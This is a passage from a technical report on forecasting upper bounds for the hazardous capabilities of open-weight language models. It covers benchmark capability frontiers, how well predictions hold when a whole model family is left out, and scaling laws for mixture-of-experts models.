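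This is encouraging for tests other than mathematics, although there are only seven named families. If none of seven independent families exceeded the boundary on a test, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. The seven are also not fully independent of the fit, because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are successors to families on the leaderboard. A first release from a new developer may differ more from those families.

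### Mathematics

The boundary for mathematics moved furthest when the researchers held model size constant. They fitted a rule that predicts the 98th percentile from parameter count and release date, with an effect of size that can change after March 2025. The table shows the rule's estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date | Rise in logits |
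|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |

A developer who had set a bound for mathematics at the earliest date and added three logits would have stated 38%.

Part of the rise reflects more compute, because this rule uses only parameter count and newer models of the same size usually train on more text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.5 times the compute of one trained on 2 trillion. At a slope of 2, that adds 1.75 logits. This would explain almost all of the rise on MMLU-Pro, which is consistent with that benchmark's stable boundary in the tests at equal compute, but it would leave more than four logits unexplained in mathematics.

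Among the newly evaluated models, the mathematics boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute. In the rule based on size, the effect of model size on this boundary roughly tripled, from 0.25 to 0.76. A small model's low score is therefore no reason to lower the bound for a larger model in the same family.

Leaked questions could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues checked for leaks by comparing scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The check cannot rule out a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about leaks from MATH itself, whose problems were public before any of the compared models came out.

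### Which benchmarks a hazardous skill resembles

Last year's boundary may still be a reasonable bound for a hazardous skill that behaves like the knowledge measured by MMLU-Pro, but it could be several logits too low for one that behaves like mathematics.

MuSR and BBH also test reasoning, and their boundaries held, so the need for reasoning is not enough to make a boundary move. Mathematics may differ because a computer can check the final answer, which lets developers train models on huge numbers of problems and reward correct solutions. Breaking into a computer system has a similarly clear outcome, so cyber capabilities may advance in the same way. Recalling facts about pathogens looks more like what MMLU-Pro tests. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure is harder to classify because it requires many steps as well as factual knowledge, and checking success takes a real experiment.

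In the leaderboard data, the boundary rose only on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the two benchmarks on which post-training helped most. A developer could therefore check more directly by fine-tuning several base models from the fitted families on material related to the hazard and measuring how much their scores improve. A large improvement would suggest that the boundary depends on post-training methods and will rise as those methods get better. The pattern comes from only six benchmarks, so it is a warning sign and cannot show how far the boundary will move.

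### Using the boundary for an open release

As a source of margins, the boundary has a clear advantage over an average with a fixed allowance, because it reflects how far good families and good post-training have lifted scores on each test at each level of compute. However, Zhang and colleagues say that a new kind of recipe or architecture could lift scores above the boundary. They would notice this when too many models in the next period exceeded it, and would then fit a new one. Refitting at that point works for planning a budget but is too late for an open release.

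The 98% is also a share of models, while a developer needs to know how many families stay below the boundary. Suppose a leaderboard holds 50 families with 100 versions each, and 2% of all versions score above the boundary. Coverage is 98% whether those 100 versions all belong to one family, which leaves 49 families entirely below the boundary, or each family has two of them, which leaves none.

Many people may fine-tune an open release, and the most capable version determines the danger. If each of 100 versions had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one would exceed it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance is lower for real versions because they resemble one another, but it can still be far above 2%. An analyst can reduce this problem by keeping only the best post-trained score for each family and estimating how those scores vary. That leaves at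 most a few dozen cases out of thousands of entries, which is too few to estimate a 98th percentile reliably.

Data are scarcer still for hazard-related tests, since nobody has run them on thousands of fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for choosing which models to evaluate and report that about 20% of the full evaluation budget is enough. In *A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers*, the part of the reproduction that covers this method, the boundary estimated from such a sample differed from the full-data boundary by 2.2 percentage points on average, and by 4.4 points in mathematics. Choosing models at random did slightly better with the same evaluation budget. A developer could therefore start with a random sample, but should add an allowance for error in the boundary.

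The compute estimate for a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether it counts active or total parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which they use, and the reproduction describes the calculation only as six times tokens times parameters. For the invented release, an analyst who counts active parameters would read the boundary at 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, where there are some data. Counting total parameters would move the reading to 1.8 × 10²⁵, beyond the largest model in the fit.

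The choice between counting active and total parameters also affects the evidence from new families, because GPT-OSS and some Nemotron models use a mixture of experts. Counting all parameters moves these models to the right on the plot, where the boundary is higher, so a model that exceeds the boundary for its active compute may appear to fall below it. Before using the boundary for a mixture-of-experts release, an analyst should plot the known mixture-of-experts models using both counts.

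Pretraining compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model, for example when it reasons at length before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that using about 25 times as much computation to run a model can make up for ten times less training compute. At a slope of 2, that increase would add 2 logits. The gains eventually level off and vary between tasks, but an outsider with the weights can choose how much computation to use. A boundary from a standard leaderboard procedure therefore covers only the amount of reasoning that the procedure allows, so a developer should run the fitted models with as much computation as a determined user could pay for.

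## How well predictions hold when a whole family is left out

All four views involve claims about families outside the fitted data, and a forecaster can test such claims on existing models. The forecaster removes one whole family from the data, fits the rule to the rest, and compares its predictions for the removed family with the actual scores. Repeating this for each family shows what errors to expect for a new developer's release.

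The tests below come from five studies published in 2026. Some treat all models from one company as a single family. Leaving out such a family is a stricter test than leaving out a single recipe, because it also removes earlier and later generations of the company's models.

When the new model had already answered part of a test, leaving its family out of the fit hardly raised the average error in predicting its full score. Predictions of how a model acts as an agent or responds to fine-tuning were much more accurate for some families than for others.

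### Siblings on both sides of a random split

A common test holds out a random fifth of the models and fits the prediction rule to the rest. If a held-out model belongs to a family of five, the chance that the other four are also held out is about 0.2⁴, or 0.2%. The rule has therefore nearly always been fitted to at least one other model from the same family.

A random split can put models from the same family in both the training and test sets, which lets a prediction rule learn that family's offset from the overall trend. Suppose offsets vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and models scatter around their own family's line with a standard deviation of 0.3. The rule's typical error is then 0.3 logits for a family whose offset it has learned, but √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85 logits, for an unseen family. A margin based on the random split would be little more than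 a third as wide as an unseen family requires.

A random split can make a rule look more accurate on new families than it is, and the size of this effect depends on whether the rule can use information specific to a family. A single line based only on compute has no term for differences between families, so its error on a random split already includes most of them. A rule with a separate intercept for each family benefits much more from having other models of the same family in the fit, as does a rule that matches a model to fitted models with similar scores. Sloth's tests kept the smallest model of the test family in the fit, so they measured the error for a family with one known member.

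### A full score from a tenth of the questions

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's full benchmark score from fewer questions. The method picks questions that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate one another, then learns from earlier models how to predict the full score from the answers.

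The researchers fitted the method to 30 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and had each new model answer 10% of the questions. They first tested it on the leaderboard's other models, which could belong to the same families as the 30. They then left out one of five families at a time (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama and 01.AI), each with 19 to 59 models.

The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1.90 points in the ordinary test and 1.92 for unseen families. The uncertainty grew from ±0.05 to ±0.18, so the results are also compatible with an error about 10% higher for unseen families.

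The unseen families also happened to be slightly easier to test. Bowyer and colleagues included a baseline that averages a model's scores on randomly chosen questions. It learns nothing from other models, so leaving a family out doesn't affect it, and its error fell from 3.51 to 3.34 points on the unseen families. Relative to that baseline, the main method's error rose by about 6%. The error of Anchor Points, which chooses questions that represent groups of similar ones, rose by 20%, from 4.54 to 5.43 points.

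The cost was probably small because, as in Ruan's forecasts, the new model's own answers already reflect its family's offset.

A difference in strength increased the error far more than a difference in family. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted their method to the weaker half of the leaderboard and tested it on the strongest 30%, the error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points. Fitting it to the weaker 70% still gave an error of 8.6 points. The researchers note that the method tends to predict too low for the best models, which is dangerous when the prediction is used as an upper bound. Simply averaging a model's scores on randomly chosen questions gave an error of only 3.8 points in both cases, so it is the better choice for a release that may be stronger than every fitted model.

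These errors also depend on test length. A tenth of a 200-question hazard-related test is 20 questions, and for a model with a true score of 50%, the plain average of 20 answers is typically off by about 11 points. A developer who can run the whole test should do so.

### Some benchmarks from others

A developer may want to predict a test that the new model has not taken at all. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, ran new models on a few benchmarks and predicted the others from the correlations among earlier models' scores. Three of the data sets served for a test with whole families left out:

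- MMLU, with 5,452 language models and 57 subjects.
- MERGED, with 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.
- MTEB, with 263 embedding models and 56 tasks. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, so these results are less relevant to the release of a language model.

In ordinary tests with five chosen benchmarks, the predictions explained 92% of the variation in the remaining scores on MMLU, 61% on MERGED and 77% on MTEB. Predictions for a left-out family were usually worse on all three. The two best methods of choosing benchmarks remained the best, so a poor choice of method does not fully explain the extra error.

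Smola also found that benchmarks chosen without considering a particular group of tasks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones. Five benchmarks that predict general ability well may therefore predict skill in virology poorly. To choose better ones, a developer needs the fitted families' scores on the hazard-related test.

### Performance as an agent

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger step, from ordinary benchmarks to tasks with many actions. It tested 15 models from eight families, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as customer-service agents for a simulated bank, where they had to help customers while following rules on identity checks and confirmation. Each model made 96 or 97 attempts.

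The researchers left out one family at a time and predicted its models' average task scores in several ways. Using only the other families' average gave an average error of 8.5 points. Adding seven general benchmark measures of the new model, such as reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, reduced the error by only 18%, to 6.9 points.

The error fell from 6.9 to 4.6 points when the prediction also used ratings of how well the model planned, chose actions and recovered from mistakes. But those ratings came from the same attempts as the task scores, so they are only available after the test has been run. For a developer who hasn't run it, 6.9 points is the better guide to the error.

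### Predicting later models with BenchPress

BenchPress, from Microsoft Research, fills gaps in a table of published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. They converted percentages to logits, put all benchmarks on a common scale and fitted

score ≈ μ + a_m + c_b + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

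Here μ is the overall level, a_m is an offset for model m, and c_b is an offset for benchmark b. The two products let a model be better at some kinds of benchmark than at others. Compute does not appear in the formula, so BenchPress's only information about a new model is that model's own scores.

The researchers tested BenchPress forward in time on 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they fitted the formula only to earlier releases, then revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. They took the median error for each model and report the middle value across the 27 models:

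- 9.20 points with one score revealed
- 4.83 points with five
- 2.57 points with ten

The median error was 4.6 points when the hidden scores were instead scattered across models already in the table. Part of any such error is unrelated to differences between families, because a change of testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

The forward test counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median error. Suppose a model has 25 published scores and the researchers reveal ten. The median of all 25 errors is then the third-smallest of the 15 real prediction errors, so 12 of the 15 real predictions are worse than the median. With five scores revealed, 12 of 20 are worse. Some of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 points therefore comes from counting revealed scores as predictions.

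A test that predicts newer models from older ones also leaves the new model's predecessors in the fit. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the same company. The change in error was not significant at their strict threshold of 0.01, although it came close on one of two measures (p = 0.011). Removing models with very similar score profiles, regardless of company, made predictions significantly worse.

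A first release from a new company can therefore be predictable if its strengths and weaknesses resemble those of a known model. The researchers acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model without a close neighbour. Recent data also help, as predictions for the newest third of the models were better when the fit used the middle third than when it used the oldest third.

The error varied about 40-fold between individual models. To identify doubtful predictions, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a risk score based on how far apart several methods' predictions are and how much data exist on similar models and benchmarks. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk scores and 3.1 points for the 60% with the lowest scores.

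The risk score is also converted into 90% prediction intervals. It is trained on hidden scores of models already in the table, so the intervals may not achieve 90% coverage for an unseen family. The risk score also estimates only the size of an error, not its direction.

Knowing a model's name can improve a forecast of its score, but not when the developer is unknown. When GPT-5.5 predicted a missing score from the scores of similar models, its median error was 3.5 points with the real names and 4.7 without them. The 4.7-point error is more realistic for an unknown developer's first release.

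### How a new family responds to fine-tuning

Two models with the same scores at release can respond differently to later fine-tuning. If one gains 2 points and the other 10, a forecast based only on their release scores predicts the same gain for both, so it must miss at least one by 4 points or more.

In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tried to detect such differences with short trial runs. They trained copies of each model on four artificial tasks, such as rewriting symbols and adding up table entries. They measured how each run changed the model's loss on mathematics, code, science, reading and general text, and used these changes to predict the effect of training on 32 real examples from one of four subjects.

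One of their methods treats the real training as a mixture of the four trial runs:

predicted change = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + a₄r₄

Each r lists the changes that one trial run caused in the new model. The weights a come from other families, for which the researchers had already measured the effect of the real training. A second method fits an ordinary regression to the same trial results.

Liu and colleagues developed the methods on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. They then applied the methods to one model from each of two unseen families, GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B, and fixed all predictions before running the real training. They measured errors in standard deviations of the responses in the original three families.

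| Prediction based on | GLM | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Average response of the three known families at matching points | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Trial runs, mixture method | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Trial runs, regression | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The best trial-run method had 34% less error for GLM and 21% less for Granite than predicting the average of the known families. Trial runs also roughly halved the error of a forecast from current capability, but that forecast was less accurate than the average.

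In the earlier tests, Liu and colleagues left out one of the three original families at a time. Predictions from the trial runs were barely better than the plain average of the other families. The best method had an error of 7.77, compared with 7.90 for that average and 9.99 for current capability.

The mixture method also failed in one subject, science, where it predicted the wrong direction for all 28 changes in GLM after training that were large enough to count. Four repetitions of the training confirmed the real direction. Later analysis of all five families showed that the weights differed between families for code, science and reading, but the result for mathematics was inconclusive. Families thus differed in how they responded to the same training, as well as in their starting points.

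These training runs lasted only eight steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Someone who wants to misuse a model can train it for thousands of steps. In another experiment on GLM, the advantage over predicting from current capability shrank with longer training, from 45% lower error at four steps to 37% at eight and 25% at sixteen.

A developer could run the harmless trials on a new model without giving it dangerous training data. But someone would still have to fine-tune models from the fitted families on dangerous data to estimate the weights.

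### The results compared

The table shows what the forecasters measured on the new model, because this affects the error as much as the method does. Errors in different rows are not directly comparable, because some are averages or medians, others give large misses extra weight, and those for fine-tuning are in standard deviations.

| Study | Prediction | Measured on the new model | Error for the new model | Error for comparison |
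|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Full test score, five unseen families | 10% of the questions | 1.92 points | 1.90 in the ordinary test |
| Smola | Other benchmarks, each family left out in turn | A few benchmark scores | Usually higher than in ordinary tests | Ordinary tests explain 61% to 92% of variation |
| Guo and colleagues | Score as a bank agent, eight unseen families | General benchmark scores | 6.9 points | 8.5 from the average of other families |
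| Guo and colleagues | The same | Benchmark scores and behaviour in the task | 4.6 points | 8.5 from the average of other families |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Other benchmarks, 27 later models | Five benchmark scores | 4.83 points | 4.6 for hidden scores in the table |
| Liu and colleagues | Change after fine-tuning, GLM | Four trial runs | 0.62 (mixture method) | 1.34 from current capability |
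| Liu and colleagues | Change after fine-tuning, Granite | Four trial runs | 0.54 (regression) | 1.17 from current capability |

Every forecast in the table used a measurement of the finished model, so the low errors do not justify a small margin for a model that does not exist yet. The closest evidence for predictions from planned size and data alone is Sloth's average error of 6.1 points on the Yi-1.5 models when it used a shared intercept.

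### Errors above the median

The width of a safety margin depends on the largest errors, which a median doesn't show. If a typical model's errors in the BenchPress test followed a normal distribution around zero, a median absolute error of 4.83 points would correspond to a standard deviation of 7.2. One score in 20 would then be more than 12 points above its prediction, or more than 22 points above if only one of the model's own scores were revealed. About half of the 27 models had larger median errors than the typical model, so they would need wider margins.

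Smola's results on an older version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, also suggest that large misses are common. No method of choosing five benchmarks did significantly better than random choice, which explained only 12% of the variation. This measure uses squared errors, so a few large misses can bring it close to zero while the median error stays small. The fitted correlations for one method suggested that its predictions would explain 76% of the variation, but they were worse than predicting each benchmark's average. A forecaster should therefore measure errors on left-out models rather than infer them from the fit.

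The bank study shows the direction of each error. Besides the task scores, Guo and colleagues predicted an overall rating of each model's behaviour, with an average error of 4.5 points. The following models did better than predicted by more than that average:

| Model | Points above the prediction |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 |
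| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 |

An upper bound with a margin equal to the average error would have been too low for five of the 15 models, from three of the eight families. Covering all 15 would have required a margin of 8 points. The largest error was 13.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that prediction was too high, so the model's score did not exceed the upper bound. A margin just large enough to cover the worst underprediction among eight families would still have a one-in-nine chance of being too small for a ninth, provided the ninth is like a random draw from the same group.

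The three Claude models all exceeded their predictions by similar amounts, so testing one of them would have improved the forecasts for the others. But of the two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro was 3.4 points above its prediction and V4 Flash was 5.7 points below. A developer who had used Flash's error to correct the forecast for Pro would have lowered that forecast by 5.7 points and increased its error from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

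For fine-tuning, a single family can account for most of the overall error. When Liu and colleagues combined the trial runs with current capability and left out each original family in turn, the error was 0.9 for Qwen, 3.6 for OLMo and 13.9 for Mistral, measured in standard deviations of the responses in the other two families. Mistral accounted for 93% of the total squared error. An analyst who had seen only Qwen and OLMo would therefore have had no reason to expect such a large error. Some of Mistral's error may reflect an unexpected loss of ability, which would not make an upper bound too low.

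## From dense models to mixture-of-experts models

Leaving out one dense family at a time measures how well predictions carry over to another dense family, but not how well they carry over from dense families to a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, the number of parameters active for each token and the total number, while a rule fitted to dense models takes only one size as input.

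Whether to predict from a mixture-of-experts model's active or total parameter count depends on the test. Its loss on general text falls between the losses of dense models of those two sizes, somewhat nearer the smaller model's. Its recall of obscure facts is similar to that of a dense model of the larger size. An analyst who uses the active count for every test will therefore tend to set the bound too low on tests of specialised knowledge.

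### Routing and the two parameter counts

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention part, which connects the tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the one or few with the highest scores.

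Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used a simple design in which the router picks one expert per token. For a model with width d, B blocks, E experts per block and a vocabulary of V tokens, the counts are

active parameters = 2dV + 13Bd²

total parameters = 2dV + (4 + 9E)Bd²

One of their models, with a width of 1,024, 16 blocks and 32 experts, has 321 million active parameters and 5.0 billion total. The two formulas give the same result when there is only one expert, so the question doesn't arise for dense models.

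Training compute depends on the active parameters, so C = 6ND estimates it correctly only if N is the active count. With the total count, the formula gives the compute needed to train a dense model of that size. An analyst might still use this larger figure, because compute is a proxy for capability on the dense curve, and the experts that are inactive for one token have been trained on others.

Even with active parameters, the formula somewhat underestimates compute. It omits operations that involve no parameters, such as comparing tokens with each other in attention, as Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*. They count the operations per token directly, and their main experiments covered designs with 7 to 17 operations per active parameter instead of 6. At 8 operations per active parameter, the invented release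 would have used 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.8 × 10²⁴. At a slope of 1 logit per tenfold increase in compute, that adds only 0.12 logits, while the choice between active and total parameters makes a difference of 1 logit.

### One formula for dense and mixture-of-experts models

Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a single formula to the final training loss of both kinds of model:

L = a · Ê^δ · N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

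N_act is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and Ê an adjusted number of experts.

- c is the lowest loss the data allow, 1.36 in their fit. It does not depend on the number of experts.
- The term with N_act is the loss due to limited model size. Because δ is negative (−0.23), adding experts reduces it. Because γ is positive (0.0098), this benefit shrinks as the active size grows.
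- The term with D is the loss due to limited data. Here ω is positive (0.55), so experts raise the term at first, but ζ is negative (−0.026), so the term falls faster with more tokens. Experts therefore pay off more in longer training runs.
- α (−0.19) and β (−0.18) set the basic rate at which loss falls with size and data, and a and b (both about 36) set the scale of the two terms.

The adjusted number of experts comes from

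1/Ê = 1 / (E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

With the fitted values of 2.07 for E_start and 290 for E_max, Ê is 2.07 for a dense model, 8.8 for a model with 8 experts and 29.7 for one with 32. It cannot exceed 290. The adjustment accounts for the overhead of routing when there are few experts and for diminishing returns when there are very many.

The researchers fitted the formula to more than 280 runs with 1 to 32 experts, up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, and up to 80 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, as the number of experts rose. Without this correction, a rule fitted to runs with 1 and 8 experts gave clearly poor settings for 32, which would have made the larger mixtures look worse than they are.

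The researchers set aside the 30 runs with the lowest loss to test extrapolation. The formula's root-mean-square error on these runs was 0.0039, and its largest error was 0.018. The formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute lowers a dense model's loss by roughly 0.24 in this range, so even the largest error equals the effect of changing compute by only about a fifth. However, they chose among candidate fits by the sum of the errors on the held-out runs and the other runs. The held-out runs therefore influenced the coefficients, and the error on new runs is probably somewhat larger.

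### How much compute the experts are worth

The fitted coefficients let us calculate how much compute a dense model would need to match a mixture. With 10²⁰ operations for training, the formula's best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters, about 12 billion in total, and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. A dense model would need about 2.9 times the compute to reach the mixture's loss.

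Counting active parameters would miss this factor of 2.9, while counting total parameters would credit the model with 18 times the compute, about six times too much.

At 10²² operations, beyond the tested range, the same calculation gives a factor of 3.5. At a slope of 2, experts would add 0.9 logits at the smaller budget and 1.1 at the larger one. In this formula, switching to a mixture works almost like a family offset, if architecture's small effect on loss-to-loss curves extends to mixtures.

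The formula needs about 14 experts to match the invented release's ratio of 200 billion total to 20 billion active parameters. It then predicts the same loss for the release as for a dense model with about 40 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the term for limited data. At 20 billion active parameters, experts no longer reduce the term for limited size (0.41 for both kinds of model), so the whole advantage comes from the data term, which is 0.09 with experts and 0.14 without. The formula is based on training runs of at most 80 billion tokens, and the paper reports a poorer fit for some heavily overtrained models. The paper treats 414 tokens per active parameter as outside the formula's range, and the invented release has 750.

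### Laws with other factors

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave total parameters their own place in the formula. They also included the number of experts that process each token (G) and the fraction of these that are shared, meaning that they process every token (S):

L = (eG + f/G + mS² + nS) · (1/N_tot^α + k/N_act^α + h · N_act/N_tot) + a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/N_act^α + ε

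The letters have different values from those in the previous formula. Three of the last four terms describe the loss from limited total size, data and active size, and the other is the lowest possible loss. The first bracket describes the layout of the experts, and the second determines how much the layout matters for a model of a given size. Loss is lowest with about seven active experts per token, of which one or two are shared.

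The term h · N_act/N_tot raises the loss when a model activates too large a share of its parameters. In the experiments, researchers kept total size fixed and made each expert larger, which left fewer experts to choose from. They studied only mixture-of-experts models, so the formula is untested for dense models, where N_act equals N_tot, and a developer cannot use it to convert a mixture into a dense equivalent.

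Zhao and colleagues ran 446 experiments and fitted the formula to models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters. They then checked it on models with up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The average error in loss was 0.0059, compared with 0.0179 and 0.0152 for two earlier kinds of scaling law refitted to the same data.

Wan and colleagues looked for the best design at each compute budget instead of a formula for the loss of any given model. They trained more than 670 models, all with 288 experts of which 8 process each token. Loss was almost flat when total parameters were 18 to 25 times the active ones, or when 4% to 5.6% of parameters were active. Zhao and colleagues calculate a much higher theoretical optimum, between 20% and 43%, but for a fixed total size, where activating more parameters adds computation. Wan and colleagues held computation fixed, so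 storing more parameters required only more memory. When Zhao and colleagues took computation into account, their recommended share fell to between 5% and 9%.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, took a theoretical approach and derived a limit on a model's expected error:

error ≲ N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act/n + B · ℓ · k · log(eM/k) / n

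Here n is the number of training examples, β the smoothness of the function the model has to learn, and d the number of dimensions in which the data effectively vary. B is the number of blocks, ℓ the length of the text, and k the number of experts, out of M, that process each token. The first two terms are the same as for a dense model of the active size. Adding experts changes only the third term, which makes the limit worse.

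In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's small experiments, however, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 experts while keeping 4 active lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, even though the third term rose by 58%. The theory is also of little use for a safety bound, because an upper limit on error gives only a minimum for how good a model will be, and a developer needs a maximum.

| Study | Factors | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
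| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Active parameters, tokens, number of experts | 5 billion total parameters, 80 billion tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | Active and total parameters, tokens, experts per token, shared experts | 9 billion total parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| Wan and colleagues | Operations per token, active and total parameters, tokens, width | 3 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Zoubeirou a Mayaki | Active parameters, examples, blocks, text length, experts in total and per token | Small and medium-sized models |

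The three empirical studies all found that adding parameters that a given token doesn't use still lowers the loss, with diminishing returns, and that the best design depends on how much compute is available.

Current open models are much larger than any of these test models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, is about 180 times the size of the largest model in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Even the smaller invented release used 6,000 times as much compute as Wan and colleagues' largest runs. Current models are closer to the test models in sparsity. Kimi-K2 and gpt-oss-120b activate 4% of their parameters or less, according to Zhao and colleagues. That is below the 6% of the sparsest model in Ludziejewski and colleagues' experiments but within the range Wan and colleagues covered.

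### Memory and reasoning

All these laws describe average loss, so they do not show which abilities the extra experts improve. Wan and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Samy Jelassi and colleagues and by Samira Abnar and colleagues, as showing that the benefit differs between memorization and reasoning. Jelassi's paper is titled *Mixture of Parrots: Experts Improve Memorization More than Reasoning*.

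A plausible reason for the difference is that extra experts add storage but not computation per token. A fact can sit in one expert until a token about that subject arrives, while working through a problem takes computation on each token.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, provides evidence from finished models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-known computer scientists, and used 1,311 of them after removing ambiguous ones. The questions ask for facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year in which a small museum opened. Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

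accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line explained 91% of the variation. It uses total parameters for mixture-of-experts models. Li checked this choice on the 41 mixture-of-experts models among the 93, and found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in their scores, while active parameters explained 41%.

A model's total parameter count seems to predict its knowledge much better than its reasoning. In smaller sets of models for which developers had published scores, total parameters explained 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points per month, while scores on SimpleQA hardly changed. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of experts, because they mix dense and mixture-of-experts models and only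 ten models had SimpleQA scores.

### Llama 4 Scout and the uncertainty in inferred size

Li mainly wanted to use the line to estimate the size of closed models from their answers. To measure the error, Li left out one open model at a time and inferred its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to about 8 percentage points of score above or below the line.

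The interval may be too narrow for an unseen family, because when Li left a model out of the fit, other models from the same family stayed in. Li had also excluded some models that refused unusually often or whose later training had damaged their recall.

One of the largest errors was for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion total parameters. Li inferred a size of about 18 billion, because the model scored about 12 points below the line. Li suggests that the model often refuses to answer. Refusals score zero, as wrong answers do, so frequent refusals make a model look smaller than it is. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one difficult level, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower.

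The inferred size of 18 billion parameters is also close to Scout's 17 billion active parameters. This could be a coincidence, since total size is clearly the better predictor across all 41 mixtures, but the score alone does not show whether a model refused to answer or lacked the knowledge. The developer of an open release can find out by fine-tuning the model to answer every question, and should do so before lowering the bound.

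Single models are a weak basis for conclusions here. Li reports that models from the GLM family match models about three times their size on knowledge, while the estimate for the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that answers without reasoning first is about a tenth of its actual size. Estimates for single models also depend on the scoring. An outside check of an earlier version of the study found that Li's description of the scoring did not match the code. In the revised paper, Li shows that the two methods give estimates of 1.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and adopts a simpler score that avoids the problem.

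### Applying a dense rule to mixture-of-experts models

A direct test would fit a rule to dense models only, use it to predict the benchmark scores of mixture-of-experts models, and compare the errors for each way of counting parameters. None of these five studies did this. Li came closest by fitting separate lines to the 52 dense models and the 41 mixtures:

- dense: accuracy = 0.245 + 0.151 · log₁₀(parameters in billions)
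- mixture of experts: accuracy = 0.282 + 0.145 · log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

The mixture line gives a recall score of 62% for a model with the invented release's parameter counts. The following table shows what an analyst would have predicted from the dense line alone.

| Size entered in the dense line | Predicted recall | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, 20 billion | 44% | 17 points |
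| Geometric mean, 63 billion | 52% | 10 points |
| Total parameters, 200 billion | 59% | 2 points |

A prediction based on active parameters would be 0.7 logits too low before the analyst allowed for any other difference between families. Even a prediction based on total parameters would be slightly low. By these lines, a dense model would need about 285 billion parameters to match the mixture, so the total count does not strictly limit recall. But the extra 2 points are small compared with the scatter between models, and may reflect newer training data in the mixtures rather than their architecture.

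### The invented release at four sizes

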